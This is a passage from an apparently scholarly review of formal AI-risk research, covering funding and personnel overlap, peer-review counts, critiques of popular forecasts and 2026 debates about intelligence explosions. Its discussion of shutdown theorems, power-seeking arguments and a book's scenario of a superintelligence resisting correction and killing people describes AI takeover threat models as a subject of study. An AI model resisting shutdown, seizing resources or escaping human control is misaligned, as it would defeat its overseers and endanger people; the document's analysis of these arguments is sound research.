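This overlap isn't improper, since a new subject has few specialists and they are the obvious people to ask for comments. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a paper in which they call their earlier results inconclusive. The overlap matters more when readers count how many papers agree. Karthik Tadepalli's preprint, for example, comes from a different institute, but he measured capability with METR's data, so an error in METR's tests could affect several calibrations at once.

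People who share a background may also overlook the same alternatives. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment theory, and that many of them had similar assumptions. The commenter concluded that the lack of progress was only weak evidence that the problem was impossible. By the same reasoning, agreement within such a group is only weak evidence that its framework is right.

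The usual reply is that the field now includes people from outside the original circle. Acemoglu, Nordhaus and Jones had established reputations in economics before they wrote about AI risk, and don't need the approval of the field's specialist funders. Goldfarb, a Toronto economist who contributed to a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, discloses grants from the Sloan Foundation and the Canadian and American research councils. Specialists also criticise one another in public. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* reports that Ord objected to assumptions about utility functions in an analysis by METR's economists, who acknowledged the simplification but argued that their main conclusion held without it.

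This is a good reply for economics but only half right for philosophy, because Thorstad, the most persistent critic of the arguments for existential risk, developed much of his case at the Global Priorities Institute. His work there shows that the circle could tolerate dissent, but he isn't an outsider who examined the field and rejected it. The funders overlapped as well. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, ran an early competition for research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy contributed money, and its adviser Amodei joined the review panel. The institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives the total as $7.1 million for 37 teams, which at least spread the money well beyond MIRI and Oxford.

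### Dependence on AI companies

Amodei co-founded Anthropic with Olah and others in 2021 and runs it. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who helped decide the 2016 grant to MIRI, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025. The economist Tom Cunningham moved in the other direction, working on OpenAI's economic research team before he joined METR, according to METR.

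Anthropic also does its own economic modelling. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* thanks Cunningham and Althoff for comments, alongside Acemoglu and many other university economists. Commenting doesn't imply endorsement, and companies probably get better models by asking critics to read them. But as a result, some of the people best placed to judge the companies' claims also know and advise the people who make them.

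Some types of work depend on the AI companies more than others. Researchers can prove theorems about an ideal agent without the companies' help. Researchers who want to test whether trained systems behave like that agent can use small public models, as Cullen and colleagues did, but only the developers have full access to the largest ones. Calibration depends on the companies most, because only they have the figures on efficiency and research spending that Cunningham and colleagues asked them to publish.

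A company that supplies the data can decide what outsiders may publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's study. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so this influence doesn't come through funding. The Technology Policy Institute proposes a research body with an irrevocable endowment, so that no funder could affect its conclusions. Such a body could criticise Anthropic without risking its income, but it would still need Anthropic's permission to see the data.

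## How much of the formal literature has been peer reviewed

Nobody has counted how many formal papers on AI risk have passed peer review. The closest evidence comes from systematic reviews of the wider literature, in which researchers search academic databases for specific phrases and screen the results using fixed criteria. The number of papers they count depends heavily on those criteria.

### Two systematic reviews

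McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases on 26 August 2020 for articles on the dangers of AI at or above the human level. They found 136 records, or 97 without duplicates, and kept 11 after reading abstracts and full texts. They found five more in the bibliographies of those articles, for a total of 16.

Eight of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used a model, such as Barrett and Baum's fault tree. Two assessed existing laws or risk standards, and one was a survey. Only three described what the AI system would do. McLean and colleagues considered this a significant weakness, because most risk assessment methods require a description of a system's tasks and goals. They concluded that peer-reviewed articles and modelling studies were both scarce, and worried that policymakers might therefore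 not take the risks seriously.

McLean and colleagues found so few papers partly because of their selection rules. They accepted only journal articles, although they acknowledged that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences. This excluded the off-switch game and the paper on interruptible agents, which peer-reviewed conferences had published by 2020. Their search phrases also included "technological singularity" but not "intelligence explosion". However, Sotala and Yampolskiy also found little peer-reviewed work in their 2015 survey of catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence, which McLean and colleagues cite. Fewer than a third of its 314 sources were peer-reviewed journal articles, and many of those weren't directly about AI.

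For *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil ran a broader search of two databases, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024. They looked for English-language papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", and found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and dropped another 29 on closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

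Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in papers from selective databases, where they had expected careful argument. Some papers treated machine consciousness as a matter of time, and others put dates or probabilities on future events, such as a 5% chance of general AI within the next few years. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues argue that numbers give such forecasts "an aura of perceived objectivity and trustworthiness".

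This is a fair criticism of probabilities that rest only on someone's judgement. It is less convincing against modelling in general, because readers can change a model's explicit assumptions and see how the result changes. Bareis and colleagues call such calculations very widespread, but they support this with examples and don't test any of the derivations. One of the few papers they praise is Thorstad's critique of the singularity hypothesis, which disputes growth models on their merits.

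The growth rate implied by the two totals, about 49% a year from 16 articles in 2020 to 81 in 2024, is meaningless. The number of distinct records found before screening less than doubled, from 97 to 188, but McLean and colleagues kept 11% of theirs, while Bareis and colleagues kept 43%. The later search also used different phrases and had a wider scope, and its results include chapters from edited books and an essay that applies a Catholic theologian's thought to machines. Both totals cover everything published up to the search date, so even two identical searches would show growth in the accumulated literature rather than in the number of papers per year.

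### Newer counts of the wider field

Reviewed research on AI safety has grown quickly. Silva and Oduro (2026), in the preprint *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 a year to about 1,300. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract, so some labels are probably wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large an increase.

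*Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, which uses Scopus, similarly finds that about 82% of the publications from 1995 to June 2025 came from the last five years.

Little of this growth seems to consist of theorems. According to Silva and Oduro, 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a test, so few of them can be purely mathematical. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) is no more specific about mathematical work. It sorts 3,437 documents into ten clusters, and AI is only one of the hazards they cover.

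Research on safety cases, a neighbouring subject, gives some idea of how much work never reaches a reviewed venue. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies of them, including 40 journal articles, 31 conference papers and 35 preprints (31%). The unreviewed share would be higher if the count included forum posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, leaves out the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

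### Where the central works appeared

The table lists 16 influential formal works. The gap is the difference between the year a work became public and the year its current venue published it, so the real delay could be almost a year shorter or longer.

| Work | First public | Present venue | Review | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, shutdown | 2014 | AAAI workshop, 2015 | Workshop | 1 |
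| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, resources | 2015 | AAAI workshop, 2016 | Workshop | 1 |
| Orseau and Armstrong, interruption | 2016 | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2016 | Conference | 0 |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | 2016 | International Joint Conference on AI, 2017 | Conference | 1 |
| Turner and colleagues, power | 2019 | NeurIPS, 2021 | Conference | 2 |
| Skalse and colleagues, hackable rewards | 2022 | NeurIPS, 2022 | Conference | 0 |
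| Krakovna and Kramar, trained agents | 2023 | Preprint | None | – |
| Alfonseca and colleagues, containment | 2016 | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021 | Journal | 5 |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, races | 2013 | *AI and Society*, 2016 | Journal | 3 |
| Thorstad, singularity hypothesis | 2022 | *Philosophical Studies*, 2024 | Journal | 2 |
| Carlsmith, six premises | 2021 | Oxford University Press volume, 2025 | Edited book | 4 |
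| Nordhaus, economic singularity | 2015 | *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, 2021 | Journal | 6 |
| Jones, growth and extinction | 2023 | *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024 | Journal | 1 |
| Davidson and colleagues, research networks | 2026 | Economics working paper | None | – |
| Ord, generation times | 2026 | Preprint | None | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues, feedback loops | 2026 | Preprint | None | – |

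Twelve of the 16 works on the list have had some form of review, though two of those appeared only at workshops. The list probably overstates the reviewed share of the whole literature, since people are more likely to remember works that reached a well-known venue. The median gap is three years for the five journal articles and half a year for the four conference papers.

Refereeing takes up only part of that time. Authors may revise a paper for years before submitting it, or try several journals. The two systematic reviews were accepted fairly quickly, McLean and colleagues' about six months after submission and Bareis and colleagues' about three. Bareis and colleagues had spent longer, almost eleven months, getting from their database search to submission.

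Most of the theorems about agents appeared at machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS published Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper on incomplete objectives in 2020 and Turner and Tadepalli's on retargetable systems in 2022, but Krakovna and Kramar's theorem remains a preprint.

Philosophers have mostly published in journals. Gallow's paper on randomly chosen desires and Thornley's first theorems on shutdown both appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. Carlsmith's calculation circulated as a report for four years before a version came out as a chapter in a book co-edited by Thorstad, one of his main critics.

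The work on AI improving itself has had the least peer review. The three 2026 papers in the table are preprints, as are those by Burtsev and Karthik Tadepalli, and Davidson published his 2023 model and his 2025 work with Eth as institute reports. The main reason may be that most of these papers are new. If the ones from 2026 take as long as the typical journal article in the table, they will appear in journals in 2029. AI algorithms would by then be 27 times as efficient as now if their efficiency triples each year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration.

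### What referees check

A referee for a theoretical paper usually asks whether the definitions are clear, the proof is correct, the result is new and the conclusions follow from it. Few referees have time to check everything. NeurIPS, for instance, lets reviewers decide whether to read the supplementary material, where authors usually put long proofs.

Small mistakes therefore get through peer review. The abstract of Skalse and colleagues' NeurIPS paper omits one of the two cases their theorem allows. Bareis and colleagues' article, which is largely about poor standards in reviewed papers, credits the AI breakthrough in Go to Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, instead of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Neither mistake affects the main argument, but both are easier to spot than an error in the middle of a long proof.

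A correct proof doesn't establish that its model resembles real AI systems. Thorstad points out that the model used by Turner and colleagues doesn't represent learning or training, so it is hard to tell from it how easily a real system could have ended up with different values. Tarsney adds that several of the theorems are about agents that maximise a discounted sum of separate rewards, or agents that developers trained to do so. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference have little reason to reject a paper for using this model, which is standard in their field. A theorem about optimal policies can also be correct and interesting even if no trained system is optimal.

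Philosophers examined the theorem's link to real AI systems more closely after NeurIPS had published it. Four years after publication, Tarsney wrote that there was still no satisfactory general formalisation of the claim that power is useful for most goals. A reader who saw only the conference's name could easily have thought that reviewers had settled the matter.

Economics referees face the same limit. They could check Jones's calculations of acceptable extinction risk, but not his assumption about how much AI will raise growth.

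### New venues for reviewed work

Editors can get better reviews by gathering papers on the subject in one place, where they can find referees who know it. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the commentaries on Chalmers's article in special issues in 2012, and *Philosophical Studies* has since published a special issue on AI safety. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence now has a special track on alignment at its main conference, with papers in AAAI (2025) and AAAI (2026).

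New journals may help too. *About the Journal*, the founding statement of *Philosophy of AI*, argues that the subject needed its own journal because interest in it was growing so fast. LMU's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026) reports that the journal opened in August 2026 and covers decision theory, formal ethics and the philosophy of AI. It would suit work like Tarsney's, which has too much mathematics for some philosophy journals.

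A group of researchers is also preparing a journal called *Alignment*. *The Alignment journal: organization, personnel, and scope* describes a board of eight senior editors, with Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay leading the start-up. The organisers plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper (*An Alignment journal: features and policies*). In one possible scheme, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early, and an excellent one could earn more than twice as much.

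They tried a cheaper version, costing about $850 per paper, at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors afterwards. The organisers admit that payment could look like another way for researchers to take philanthropic money, and that editors might reward their friends. But they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on reviewing it would add little to the total.

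Their other experiment may be more useful for formal work. One reviewer of each accepted paper will write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier research. Reviewers could use it to say that they accept a theorem's proof but doubt that its assumptions hold for trained systems. An ordinary acceptance doesn't convey this doubt to readers.

It is less clear what the journal should publish. A commenter on *An alignment journal: coming soon* argued that "theoretical AI safety" would better describe the journal's actual scope, because much foundational work isn't about alignment. For instance, someone could prove that a shutdown button works without showing how to give an AI system the right values.

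### Speed and outside scrutiny

Many people in the field have relied on forums instead of journals. *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopedia entry about the site, dates its official launch to 29 October 2018. Pablo (2022) quotes the site's founders as writing that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal, but that an online forum could offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

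Public comment has improved some formal work, such as Carlsmith's report. Readers can also follow the whole exchange, whereas journals usually keep referees' reports confidential.

The quality of this review is very uneven, though. The organisers of *Alignment* say that work on forums often gets no deep expert review unless it is extremely popular. *The case for a journal of AI alignment* made a similar complaint, but one commenter doubted that journals were any better. He had published several peer-reviewed physics papers, and the only useful feedback he remembered came from a referee who found a typo.

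The strongest argument against journals is that AI changes faster than they can publish. This is a good reason to make papers public before they are reviewed, and nearly everyone in this field already does. Every reviewed work in the table with a gap of a year or more was available to readers in the meantime. The wait mostly delays formal approval, which may matter to policymakers. McLean and colleagues note that bodies such as the World Health Organization base their advice on reviewed research.

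Critics of unreviewed work worry that forum commenters and institute colleagues share too many assumptions. A journal can send a paper to someone who has never read LessWrong and has no stake in the conclusion. This works best in established disciplines such as economics, where many referees understand growth models. Few people outside AI safety have thought much about corrigibility, so an editor who wants an expert to review a paper on shutdown may have to choose from the same small group. Bareis and colleagues' findings also suggest that outside review doesn't reliably remove weak arguments, although nobody knows how many worse papers the same journals rejected.

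Delay harms calibrations more than proofs. A correct proof will still be correct in five years, so sending it to a slow and careful journal does little harm. A calibration can be out of date before a referee reads it. For papers like the one by Cunningham and colleagues, it is more useful to publish the data and code at once and pay a few outside economists to look for mistakes within weeks. Software might do some of this checking. The organisers of *Alignment* mention a service that uses AI to review a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50. They plan to let reviewers use such tools, but will hold the reviewers responsible for what they write.

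## How the formal work compares with essays, forum posts and popular books

A theorem or growth model usually covers one step on the way from present AI systems to an outcome such as human extinction. Essays and popular books can cover the whole route, come out quickly and reach people who would never read a proof, and their writers don't have to state their assumptions precisely. The two kinds of writing overlap a good deal, since some bloggers build models and some technical papers use numbers from forum posts.

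### A bestseller and its reviewers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent machine with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They give no date. Their argument starts from the fact that developers make AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until a system does well in training. Evolution similarly selected people for having children, but people ended up with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with goals just as far from what its makers wanted, and to kill people for their resources or to stop them from interfering.

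The book argues mainly through parables and analogies, although Yudkowsky asked for explicit curves in his 2013 report. Several of the book's claims have formal counterparts.

| Claim in the book | Closest formal work | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces goals that nobody intended | Krakovna and Kramar on goals that fit the training rewards | Which of these goals real training produces |
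| Most such goals favour taking resources and avoiding shutdown | Theorems on optimal agents and on agents with random desires | That trained systems resemble these agents |
| People couldn't correct the system | Theorems on off switches | That a real system would resist |
| A superintelligence would defeat humanity | None, though Cohen and colleagues assume something similar | All of it |
| Everyone would die | None, though Carlsmith estimates the risk of a related outcome | All of it |

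The title therefore expresses far more certainty than any theorem supports. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose by comparing the situation to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to the best program without knowing which moves it will make. This is a good answer to people who demand a detailed account of how an AI system would win. It is weaker evidence that the system would win whatever the circumstances, because a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while a new AI system would start on computers that people own.

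Reviewers focused on whether people would get more than one chance. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that it barely defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, although its argument seems to need one. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument works without an explosion. The philosopher William MacAskill also doubted that progress would be so sudden. He questioned the comparison with evolution too, since developers can examine a system during training and change what they don't like.

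The book answers that a safety method can work on every system too weak to escape and still fail on the first one that can. This is true however slowly AI improves. But if progress is gradual, developers could test their methods on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one, which should make failure less likely than after a sudden jump. The growth models can help show how large the jump might be, but there is no theorem about how well safety methods carry over from one system to the next.

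### "AI 2027" and its timelines model

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about an imaginary company that automates its own research. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The story reached readers that few theorems reach, including JD Vance, the American vice-president, who said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it.

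Unlike the book, the scenario came with quantitative forecasts. One extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers at much lower cost and higher speed. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

A physicist who blogs as titotal attacked this version in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes a time $T$, all the doublings together take

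$$T + 0.9T + 0.9^2T + \dots = 10T.$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at a fixed date, and the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. Suppose $T$ is five months and the target is a task that takes a person a month of full-time work (167 hours).

| Time horizon today | Months to target if every doubling takes 5 months | Months to target if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
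| 15 minutes | 47 | 31 |
| 1 second | 96 | 43 |

If each doubling of the task length AI can manage takes less time than the last, a system limited to one-second tasks today would reach the target just a year later than one that could manage 15-minute tasks. A forecast with this property follows mostly from the assumed curve.

titotal also pointed out that a curve in a widely shared graph had not come from the model itself. Eli Lifland, who led the work on the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the explanation of the model. He defended the general shape of the curve on the grounds that an AI system able to do very long tasks may need few new skills to do even longer ones. This is a reason to expect some shortening, but it doesn't favour 10% over 3%, which would make the total $33T$.

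A new model replaced the scenario's original one in December 2025. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

titotal could find these problems because the authors had published their equations and code. A reader who disagrees with the parable at the start of a chapter has nothing similar to check. But the model's faults didn't have much effect on the story itself, which most readers would have found more memorable than its appendices.

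Work with graphs and numbers isn't always carefully checked either. In the preprint *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi criticises the book and *AI 2027* for relying on an intelligence explosion that nobody has observed. His main graph shows steady progress with no sudden acceleration. But he calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a standard formula for how performance improves with it, so the line would look smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself.

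El Louadi's other graph shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. However, scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

El Louadi also argues that talk of extinction distracts governments from unemployment, biased systems and the power of a few large companies. It is reasonable to ask whether a bestseller has this effect, but the formal work on AI risk contains almost nothing on the question. Answering it would require evidence about how politicians divide their attention.

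### The dispute over self-improvement in late 2026

On 27 September 2026, 13 days after Cunningham and colleagues released their paper on recursive self-improvement, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptical reply to the idea of a runaway loop. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He credits his chart to a model on the Elasticity Institute's website, apparently the one by Cunningham and colleagues.

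Cunningham and colleagues' own central estimate was much less pessimistic. They estimated the strength of the loop at 0.56, so it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger to reach 1. But they called this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and it depends on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. The same formula gives very different answers for other gains.

| Gain in research productivity | Loop strength | How much stronger the loop must become |
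|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 7.3 times |

The two lower gains are the ends of the range that technical workers reported to METR. Using a different survey's figures in the preprint's equation could therefore give a result like Naam's. The blog post and the preprint disagree mainly about an input that nobody has measured well.

METR's later study of Anthropic is evidence against the lower estimates. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. If that strength stayed constant, the loop would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, whereas METR's range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times. However, AI may not have caused all of that acceleration. Naam had also already written that he might be one of the many forecasters who have underestimated AI.

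Naam relied partly on data from OpenAI, which had reported that its models, without human help, completed 86% of real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He argues that self-improvement without people would require long chains of such tasks. If ten of them had to succeed in a row with no retries, the chance of finishing would be about 22%. An agent that can notice its mistakes and try again would do better, but OpenAI's figures suggest that people still have to step in often.

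Naam also used the data to question whether AI was progressing as fast as in *AI 2027*. By his account, the scenario forecast that AI would complete 11-hour tasks 80% of the time by July 2026. At the same reliability, OpenAI's models managed research tasks of about 15 minutes that month, about 1/44 of the forecast length. He acknowledged that the two sets of tasks were different.

The scenario's forecast concerned well-defined coding tasks like METR's. Extrapolating from test scores, Naam estimated about 4 hours on such tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. By that measure, Sol was about one and a half doublings behind the July forecast. The 44-fold gap is better evidence of how poorly results on well-defined tasks carry over to real research than of how far Sol was behind the forecast.

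The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published another sceptical post in November and warned readers that it contained Greek letters and two models. According to Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas studies the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind and is a professor at the University of Chicago. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises their argument that progress has accelerated, but each further unit of it has required more research spending. Garicano and Imas estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

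This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because a growing AI workforce could still outweigh the difficulty. The post by Garicano and Imas is nevertheless closer to the formal literature than many peer-reviewed essays on AI risk are.

Their post attracted less attention than one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI systems improved very quickly once they could practise on problems with checkable answers. When Smith linked to both posts about a week after they appeared, Patel's had 547 likes and theirs had 65. Likes are a poor measure of influence, and Patel is better known, but a post with two models is also clearly harder to read.

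Patel also uses numbers, estimating that an automated researcher that works ten times as fast as a person and never stops could do about 50 times as much work in a week. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a week has 168 hours and people work about 40 of them. But 50 times as much work produces 50 times as much progress only if computing power and other inputs don't run short, and economists built their models to study that condition.

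Smith, an economist whose blog published Naam's post, questioned whether the dispute deserves so much attention. He argued that if an explosion begins at some level of capability, slowing AI down only postpones it. Halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. He also expects AI to become superhuman in most fields at its current rate of progress, so life might look much the same with or without an explosion.

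Smith's second point agrees with a result from the formal work, that a large but limited acceleration could be nearly as disruptive as a singularity. His first point is less convincing, because a delay of two to five years is valuable if people use it to learn something, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adopting risky technologies. Smith assumes that alignment research would fall hopelessly behind once an explosion began. If he is right, that research would be most useful in the years beforehand.

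### The 22-author paper of September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* for policymakers. The 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and say preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

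Most of the paper is prose. The main text reviews evidence, describes risks and proposes policies, while the supplementary materials contain the growth equation and the calculations. The equation is Jones's, applied to the case where AI does all the research, and it leaves out shortages of data and computing power. Progress accelerates if the return to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$, is above 1.

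The values for $r$ come from a forum post. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging their results, Chan and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

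$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Ideas get much harder to find in this calculation, as Garicano and Imas concluded, but the growing workforce more than makes up for it.

The estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are less certain than the result suggests. In Jones's equation, $\lambda$ is normally at most 1. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With a $\lambda$ of 1 and the same $r$, progress still accelerates, but it takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. If $r$ were only 1.05, this would take more than ten years, which would hardly count as an explosion by the paper's definition.

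The return could also be below 1, since the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. According to an automatically generated summary on the forum, Ho and Whitfill also found that allowing for limited computing power could cut the return by about a factor of three, to below 1. They call for experiments in the title of their post, but a reader who sees only the 17-month figure might not realise how much they wanted better data.

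Chan and colleagues disclose most of these problems. They note that past estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made research look more productive than it was. They also find it "frustratingly" unclear how a single measure of software quality should combine improvements in efficiency and capability.

The rest of the paper's formal content also comes from other work. On hard-to-automate tasks, it cites the network model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. On computing power, it uses Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and treats their conflicting results as mixed evidence. Its view of the present situation comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that the loop was still too weak. Davidson, Eth and Korinek helped write this paper and develop some of the models it cites, so it isn't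 independent confirmation of those models.

Chan and colleagues use simple division to reach an original-looking number, 20 million automated researchers. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and divide this by the 500,000 or so tokens they assume an AI system uses to do a researcher's daily work. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate also assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

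The paper goes furthest beyond the models in its discussion of consequences. It warns that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, that people could lose control of AI systems, and that whoever led the intelligence explosion could escape the usual checks on power. It gives concrete reasons. For example, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. However, it doesn't calculate the probability of any of these outcomes.

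The formal work may help policy most by showing what governments need to know. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, because the returns to research can't be estimated well without these figures. They also propose outside auditors, tools for pausing automated research, and international agreements. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely could still support most of these proposals, because the preparations would take years and the harm could be severe.

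Even a well-estimated model of AI research wouldn't settle how far the consequences would spread. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence in every field. He warns that he makes "bombastic claims", often flippantly, but he disputes a step that many growth models leave out because they use one quantity for every kind of ability. Cunningham and colleagues represent the same doubt more carefully by modelling narrow and broad abilities separately.

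Writers also describe the same evidence differently. Chan and colleagues report that AI, with people supervising only at a high level, did 1% of Anthropic's research work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Naam, writing about Anthropic's data on how much AI contributes to its research, stresses that the data contain no cases of AI completing such work entirely on its own. Both statements can be true, but they give readers very different impressions of how close full automation is.

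### What AI researchers think

Practitioners also disagree about automated research, partly according to where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

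Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then does parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

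Not everyone who believed in this path expected an explosion. In 16 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, and in 11 they mentioned limits on computing power. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce ideas in large numbers.

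Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed AI self-improvement at work and that their managers encouraged this, but one doctoral student said academics who raised the subject risked being taken for crackpots.

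The participants offered several explanations for this split. People inside the companies had seen AI improve first-hand and had watched earlier predictions of its limits fail. But researchers who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such a company, and sceptics pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. The interviews can't show which explanation matters most, or which group is right.

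Field and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents AI researchers in general. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found some of those invited by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and others through recommendations and professional contacts, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the subject. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude, an AI system, sorted the participants' positions for the main charts.

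According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced research abilities to themselves. In the results, however, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, while 20% expected a public release and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances. The two figures may come from slightly different questions, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

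The interviews and the growth models define an explosion differently. Field and colleagues told participants that it meant exponential growth in AI capabilities, in a process that eventually needs no human involvement. In Jones's equation, exponential growth is only the borderline case. A researcher who expected an intelligence explosion in the interviews' sense might therefore reject the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe.
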